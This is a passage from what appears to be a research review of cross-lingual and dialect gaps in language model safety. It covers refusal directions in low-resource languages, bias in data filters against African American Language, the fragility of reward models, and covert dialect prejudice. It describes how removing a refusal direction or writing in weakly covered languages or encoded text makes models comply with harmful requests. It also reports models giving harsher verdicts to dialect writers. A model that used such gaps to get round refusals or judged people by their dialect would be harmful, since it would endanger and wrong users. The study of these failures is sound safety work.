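By this measure, removing the English direction eliminated about 81% of the few refusals left in Bashkir and 89% of those in Tajik. Adding it cut compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. So the model could refuse in these languages, but the requests seldom triggered a refusal.

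Directions calculated from the weaker languages worked less well. Removing the Bashkir direction left compliance in English at about 6%. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 5% to 33% in English and from 25% to 72% in Belarusian. Ivanova concludes that neither direction reliably affects refusal in any language, but given her figures, that seems too absolute for Tajik.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured how much of the English signal appears in four African languages. They calculated the difference between harmful and harmless requests in each language, then measured how far it pointed in the English direction. A score of 100% would mean the full English signal was present, and a negative score means the difference pointed the opposite way.

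| Language | Script | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | Latin | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| Hausa | Latin | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | Latin | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Amharic | Ge'ez | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |

Oppong and colleagues take this as strong evidence against a universal representation of harm. But the table covers only layer 16 of each model, and the signal may appear at different depths in different languages. In Ivanova's model, the Bashkir direction had almost nothing in common with the English one at layer 30, but came closest to it around layers 35 to 40. The African study also measured only activations, so it doesn't show how often the models would have given harmful answers.

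These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. A model can have one refusal mechanism that works in many languages but is only weakly activated by requests in some of them, such as Bashkir. Users who write in those languages then get little protection from it, even though removing it makes the model comply in every language and strengthening it helps in every language. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) supports this account. Languages that shared more internal safety pathways with high-resource languages were initially safer, and they lost more of that safety when the researchers blocked the shared pathways.

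The strength of the signal seems to depend partly on how well a model knows the language. On a scale of language resources from 0 to 5, English scores 5, Belarusian 3, Yoruba 2, and Bashkir and Tajik 1. Compliance in Ivanova's model generally rose as these scores fell, from 4.9% in English to 61.5% in Yoruba and about 90% in Bashkir and Tajik. The number of speakers predicts compliance much less well, since Yoruba has 47 million and Belarusian about 5 million. Similarity to a language the model knows well may also help. Belarusian is close to Russian, and safety training also transferred well between Spanish and Portuguese.

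### Whether the script matters

Script alone cannot explain the gap. The same model complied with 24.7% of requests in Belarusian but about 90% in Bashkir and Tajik, although all three languages use Cyrillic letters. Yoruba uses Latin letters, like English, but all three models in Wang and colleagues' study did far worse in it than in Russian, Arabic or Thai. A gap also appeared among the 12 European languages, which all use the Latin alphabet.

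Script could still have a smaller effect. Lemofouet and colleagues note that tokenizers often fragment text in under-represented scripts, much as they fragment misspelled English.

Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026) ran a more controlled test of script using reading comprehension. In *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, they fine-tuned seven models on 4,800 questions in Arabic dialects and tested them in six other languages. Hebrew, Amharic and Maltese are related to Arabic, while Japanese, Korean and French are unrelated and served as comparisons. Like Arabic, Hebrew is written in an abjad, a script that writes mainly consonants, but its letters are different. Maltese uses the Latin alphabet.

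Hebrew was the only test language that shared Arabic's script type, so it should have gained most if a similar script helped. In GPT-OSS-120B, Hebrew scores rose by 44 points, but Maltese rose by 41, French by 33 and Korean by 32. DeepSeek-V3.1, which was already good at the task, gained only 3 points in Hebrew. Adjusted for each model's starting score, the advantage of sharing a script type was 4.9 points, with a standard error of 4.2. With only one language of that script type and 100 questions per language, the result is consistent with either no effect or a moderate one.

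The training seems to have taught the weaker models how to handle the question format, since letting them reason before answering produced similar gains without any training. Such a habit can evidently spread to languages with quite different scripts. The study measured only reading, so it doesn't show whether refusal or honesty would spread as easily.

Comparing one language in two scripts would separate the effect of script from the effects of vocabulary and grammar. Tajik and Farsi come close to being such a pair, because speakers of one can largely understand the other, but Tajik uses Cyrillic letters and Farsi uses Arabic ones. Ivanova tested only Tajik. Serbian would allow a closer comparison, because a simple rule can convert its Cyrillic spelling into Latin letters without translation. Researchers could teach a model to refuse in one alphabet and test whether it also refuses in the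 other.

### Culture and moral judgement

A test translated from English can miss harms that matter to speakers of another language. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a model working in Hausa that presented toxic local products as safe for people. A standard set of American or British requests would probably not include those products.

Oppong and colleagues tried to separate culture from language. Native speakers corrected literal translations of harmful requests, then rewrote them with local references and natural phrasing. Within each language, the two versions shifted the models' activations in almost the same direction, with similarity scores between 0.95 and 0.996, where 1 means identical. Local phrasing therefore had a small effect compared with switching from English. In Qwen2.5, for example, 8.6% of the English signal remained in Twi with literal translations and 6.6% with localised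 ones.

The researchers suggest that the models understood the requests but did not connect them to their safety mechanisms. The similarity scores can't establish that, because a model could misunderstand both versions in the same way.

Refusal is also a narrow measure of values. A model might refuse the same harmful requests in English and Hausa but give different answers about whether a person should lie to protect a relative. Testing this would require asking the same moral questions in both languages and comparing how often the model takes each position. Translators would need to be careful with words such as "duty" and "honour", since a small difference in meaning could change the answer even if the model's values were the same in both languages.

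## How filters, raters and reward models treat non-standard text

Spelling and dialect could affect a model's values even if the model learned nothing from them directly. Developers use automatic filters to choose which web pages go into pretraining, and human raters and reward models to choose which answers to reinforce. If any of these treats one way of writing worse than another, the model learns from a different mix of texts and answers.

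Most of the research concerns African American Language, also called African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar that many Black Americans speak. In this dialect, "She don't be telling no lies" means that she isn't in the habit of lying. If a post contained this sentence, a quality filter might give it a low score because of the grammar, since these filters score how closely a text resembles writing that their developers consider good. A toxicity filter might misclassify the dialect as rude, or reject the whole page because of a swear word elsewhere on it. If a chatbot wrote the same sentence, a human rater who regards the dialect as bad English might prefer an answer with the same meaning in mainstream English. A reward model trained on such ratings could learn that preference and apply it to every answer it scores.

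None of these steps involves an opinion about honesty. Removing the post changes what a model learns about honesty only if people who write in the dialect tend to write different things about it. Even then, the effect on the model's overall views would probably be small, because so little training text is in the dialect. Removal more plausibly affects how the model treats people who write this way, since it would see few examples of their writing and few good answers to it.

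### What filters remove

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a collection of 365 million web documents used to train the T5 models. C4's creators had removed lines without closing punctuation, pages with fewer than five sentences, and every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

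Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without the word list to see what the list had removed. A classifier trained on 60 million tweets assigned each document to the variety of English it most resembled. The word list had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. It was also a crude way to find offensive text, since only 31% of a sample of the removed documents fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups dealt with medicine, science, law or politics.

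A word list matches particular words, not grammar or spelling in general. This one included a racial slur that some Black speakers use among themselves in a reclaimed sense, which may explain some of the difference.

The classifier is another reason to treat the 42% with caution. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, used the same classifier on C4 and asked three native speakers of African American Language to check a sample of the results. Fewer than half of the texts assigned to the dialect had recognisable features of it. The share was lowest, at 23%, among the texts the classifier was most confident about. Many were lists of search terms or musicians' names. The word list therefore removed a lot of text that the classifier linked to Black Americans, but much of it was not ordinary writing in the dialect.

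Deas and colleagues also tested 16 model-based filters that assess a text's language, toxicity or quality. They ran the filters on equal numbers of dialect and mainstream texts from RedPajama-v2, a large, lightly filtered web collection, and 13 of the 16 gave the dialect texts lower scores on average. Surprisingly, two of the three exceptions were trained with Wikipedia among their examples of good text, even though Wikipedia is written mostly in mainstream English.

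The two sets of texts were not translations of each other, and the dialect texts were about a third shorter, so some filters' scores may reflect topic or length. An average score also doesn't show how many texts a filter would remove, which depends on the cut-off a developer sets. Still, the results fit what Deas and colleagues found in finished collections, where the classifier assigned 0.18% of RedPajama-v2 to the dialect but only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, a strictly filtered collection of educational pages. The training data for commercial models such as GPT-4o is not public, and their filters may behave differently.

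### Human raters and the models trained on them

Developers publish little about the people who rate answers for preference training. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that people who don't speak African American Language often see it as obscene or offensive, and that raters' attitudes influence how they label hate speech. Toxicity detectors have also been more likely to label tweets in the dialect as offensive. Raters who compare chatbot answers could well share these attitudes, but none of this research measured how much such attitudes affect preference data.

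Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on 1,843 examples from RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model should give the better of two answers a higher score. They then used fixed rules to rewrite each request and both answers in African American Language, changing the grammar and respelling words to reflect pronunciation. All 17 models were less accurate on the rewritten versions. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models.

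One example asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. A reward model correctly preferred the answer that refused in the mainstream English version, but preferred the answer that gave a PIN in the dialect version. Training on such scores would reward a model for protecting privacy in one dialect and violating it in another. But a few striking examples can make the damage look more systematic than it is. This reward model's overall accuracy fell by only about one point, so it must have switched from the wrong answer to the right one nearly as often as the reverse.

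All 17 reward models scored the same answer higher in mainstream English than in the dialect, even when the user had written in the dialect. Training a chatbot on these scores would teach it to reply in mainstream English, which is a change of style rather than values.

Reward models may not prefer mainstream English to the dialect as people write it. The rules for converting text into the dialect can produce awkward sentences, and speakers of the dialect rated the naturalness of text with the altered spellings at only about 3 out of 5 on average. On 2,365 pairs written by people, six reward models preferred mainstream English, nine preferred African American Language and two had no significant preference. Most of these texts were social media posts without a request before them, unlike the text reward models normally score. The evidence that reward models are less accurate in the dialect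 is therefore stronger than the evidence that they score it lower.

### Reward models and small changes of spelling

Some of the 4-point loss may have little to do with dialect, because other changes also easily reduce reward models' accuracy. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered RewardBench examples in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. One kind of typo replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard in 30% of the words. They added these typos to the request and both answers, so neither answer had an advantage. The table shows how often five of the ten reward models they tested chose the better answer. Guessing would give 50%.

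| Reward model | Original | Keyboard typos | Paraphrased | Look-alike letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 91% | 87% | 75% | 59% |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 75% | 81% | 65% | 55% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 88% | 82% | 80% | 53% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 83% | 66% | 68% | 63% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B | 92% | 90% | 82% | 59% |

Typos lowered accuracy by about 5 points on average across all ten models, close to the loss Mire and colleagues found for dialect. The comparison is rough because the two studies used mostly different reward models. Look-alike letters lowered accuracy far more, and several models did little better than guessing. Paraphrasing left the spelling correct, but it lowered accuracy more than typos did for four of the five models in the table. Reward models therefore seem to depend on exact wording as well as spelling.

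When Wu and colleagues encoded only the request and included an explanation of the code, the accuracy of one 8-billion-parameter reward model fell from 92% to 28%. It chose the wrong answer much more often than chance, so a developer who trained a language model on its scores would teach the opposite of what the raters wanted.

To make reward models more consistent, Wu and colleagues trained one to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. For each answer, training tries to minimise:

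loss = (score − target score)² + α × (score − score of the paraphrase)²

The number α sets the weight on consistency, and the researchers mostly used 10. Suppose the target score is 4, and the model gives 4 to the original answer but 3 to its paraphrase. The first part of the loss is 0 because the original answer's score matches the target, but the second part is 10 × (4 − 3)² = 10. The model can reduce the loss only by bringing the two scores closer together.

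Training on paraphrases also helped the reward model handle kinds of changes it had not been trained on. On difficult conversations, its accuracy fell by 8.7 points across all the changes, compared with 16.6 for an ordinary reward model. On safety questions, the drop shrank from 9.2 to 5.8 points, but mainly because the new model was less accurate to begin with. It scored lower than the ordinary model on both the original safety questions (78.9% compared with 84.6%) and the altered ones (73.1% compared with 75.3%). The researchers suggest that its training data lacked safety examples.

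Because both answers always had the same kind of distortion, this test doesn't show whether a reward model would choose a well-spelled bad answer over a misspelled good one. A researcher could test this by pairing an honest answer containing typos with a flattering answer in perfect English, then moving the typos to the flattering answer. If the reward model preferred the answer without typos both times, preference training could teach flattery just because the flattering answers had fewer typos. The automated judge that marked down harmless swearing made a similar mistake.

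### Judging people by how they write

A person's spelling or dialect can also bias a model's decisions against them, which violates the value of avoiding stereotypes. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. *Nature* published the study as *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*.

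The researchers took 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English, and a second set in which the tweets in the two dialects did not match in meaning. They put each tweet into a prompt that did not mention race, such as "A person who says ... tends to be", and compared the probabilities of words such as "lazy" and "intelligent".

The models associated the dialect with strongly negative words, including "dirty", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked about African Americans by name, GPT-4's top five words were all positive, among them "intelligent" and "brilliant". A conventional test for stereotypes would therefore have missed the negative associations with the dialect.

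In imaginary trials, the only evidence was a text by the defendant, which had no connection with the crime.

| Model | Outcome | African American English | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models tested | Conviction | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| All models tested | Death sentence for murder | 27.7% | 22.8% |
| GPT-4 | Conviction | 49.8% | 35.3% |
| GPT-4 | Death sentence for murder | 10.5% | 6.2% |

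Training on human feedback did not seem to solve the problem. When prompts named African Americans, GPT-3.5, which had this training, associated much more favourable words with them than GPT-3 did. The words' average favourability rose from −0.22 to 1.05 on a scale from −2 to 2. When prompts used African American English instead, the average stayed close to −1 for both models. The training had improved what the model said about the group without changing how it judged someone who wrote like a member of that group. Similarly, safety training in plain English often had little effect on encoded requests.

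Spelling alone evoked the stereotypes. GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated them more strongly with words such as "chattin" than with "chatting", although grammatical features such as "she be drinking" usually had a larger effect. The researchers also changed a quarter of the words in standard English tweets at random, by altering letters or whole words. This text was much harder for the models to predict than the dialect, but it evoked the stereotypes significantly less. The effect apparently depended more on whom the models associated with the text than on how unusual the text was. This supports the idea that a respelling linked to a stigmatised group may affect a model differently from random typos, though the experiment tested only how models judge writers and did not examine what models learn from those writers' text.

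These results don't show whether current models have the same prejudice. GPT-4 was the newest model in the study, and the researchers tested individual spellings only on much older models. Within the model families they studied, larger models understood the dialect better but showed more hidden prejudice, so greater ability alone is no reason to expect less of it.

Style can also influence practical advice. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) varied the patient's gender, the style or the format of medical texts and asked both clinicians and models whether the patient could manage at home, should see a clinician or needed further resources. When the clinical content stayed the same, changes to gender and language style altered the models' recommendations more than the clinicians'. Style here includes tone, which can legitimately suggest how worried a patient is, so the result doesn't isolate the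 effect of spelling. A researcher could isolate it by adding typos to patients' messages while leaving every symptom and expression of worry unchanged.

### Training on popular posts

Short, informal posts are an obvious target for quality filters. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) claims that training on such text makes models less safe and gives them undesirable personality traits.

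The researchers continued the pretraining of four models on Twitter posts, using about 1.2 million tokens for each version. They defined junk in two ways. The first definition covered posts with fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total, and the control posts had more than 100 tokens and none of these responses. For the second, GPT-4o-mini classified posts as junk or high quality based on their content and style. The researchers then instruction-tuned all the models on 5,000 Alpaca examples.

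The table shows results for Llama3-8B on a scale from 0 to 100. The risk scores come from GPT-4o's ratings of answers to harmful requests, not from the share of requests the model answered. "Psychopathy" and "agreeableness" describe the model's choices in multiple-choice scenarios.

| Posts used in training | Risk on AdvBench | Psychopathy | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only instruction tuning | 61.4 | 2.2 | 75.6 |
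| Long and unpopular | 68.0 | 39.7 | 75.3 |
| Short and popular | 88.8 | 75.7 | 64.3 |
| Classified as high quality | 83.8 | 25.8 | 70.6 |
| Classified as junk | 84.4 | 46.1 | 82.0 |

Short, popular posts did considerably more harm than long, unpopular ones. But when GPT-4o-mini sorted the posts by quality instead, the high- and low-quality groups raised the AdvBench score almost equally. Much of the change in personality came from training on posts of any kind, since even the long, unpopular ones raised the psychopathy score from 2.2 to 39.7. That score also did not rise steadily with the share of short, popular posts. It was 29.4 when they made up half of the training posts, lower than when there were none.

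Xing and colleagues tried to separate the effect of length from that of popularity. Junk raised the AdvBench score by 28.6 points more than the control posts did when the groups differed only in length, and by 6.4 points more when they differed only in popularity. Popularity mattered more for reasoning, but most of the effect on safety seems to be connected with length. A model trained on very short texts might give shorter answers or skip the thinking that leads to a refusal, without having learned worse values from the content of those texts.

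These comparisons don't isolate the effect of spelling. Short, popular posts may well contain more slang, abbreviations and capitals, but they also differ in topic and in who wrote them. The instructions for GPT-4o-mini listed exaggerated claims, clickbait wording and showing off as signs of junk, so that comparison also mixes style with content. The researchers excluded posts containing non-ASCII characters, so emojis and look-alike letters can't be the cause, but ordinary misspellings and capitals could be. To measure the effect of spelling, they could train one model on the original junk posts and another on the same posts with only the spelling and capitals corrected.

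The damage persisted after instruction tuning on the full 50,000 Alpaca examples, with the AdvBench score still 17.4 points from the baseline. But fine-tuning on Alpaca can itself weaken refusal, so training on examples of refusals would have been a fairer test of whether the damage was reversible.

### What cleaning gains and loses

Developers have good reasons to clean web text. Deas and colleagues' annotators found fewer inappropriate and stereotyping texts in C4 after word-list filtering than before it, so the filter partly worked. They still judged 28.9% of the remaining dialect texts inappropriate for a model to generate and 24.5% likely to reinforce stereotypes, although they agreed very little on these two questions.

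Keeping more text with features of African American Language would not necessarily represent its speakers better. Annotators thought 51% of such texts in filtered C4 were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of those did not appear to be written by a person, and others came from companies imitating the dialect in advertisements. A model trained on more of this material might learn a caricature of the dialect.

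Filtering by form is a poor way to remove caricatures of a dialect, because a filter that penalises the dialect's grammar also penalises its real speakers. The word list reduced every dialect feature that Deas and colleagues measured, some much more than others. Sentences without "is", such as "he running", were the most common feature before filtering but far less common afterwards. A model may then learn about these speakers mainly from people who write about them or mock them. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that the hidden prejudice arises this way, because developers filter out open racism but have no comparable way to remove mockery of a dialect.

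The source of the text may matter more than the choice of filter. Most of the 16 filters were more likely to keep transcripts of natural conversation in the dialect than tweets or song lyrics, but such transcripts are rare online. Developers could collect more of them with the speakers' consent, which would avoid some of the privacy problems of scraping. They could also test a filter on pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in each dialect, and adjust it if it rejected one version more often. More text alone might not be enough, because larger models understood the dialect better but were also more prejudiced.

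A chatbot can understand a dialect better without writing in it. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which speakers of African American Language found a chatbot that used it less desirable and less trustworthy than one that used standard English. A reward model that favours replies in standard English may therefore match what some of these users want, but one that scores an unsafe answer above a safe one because the request is in their dialect does not.

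Correcting an accidental typo, such as "teh" for "the", makes text easier for a model to process without removing anyone's way of speaking. But a spellchecker that fixes "teh" might also change "feelin" to "feeling", so a developer who wants to keep the dialect would have to specify which differences are mistakes.
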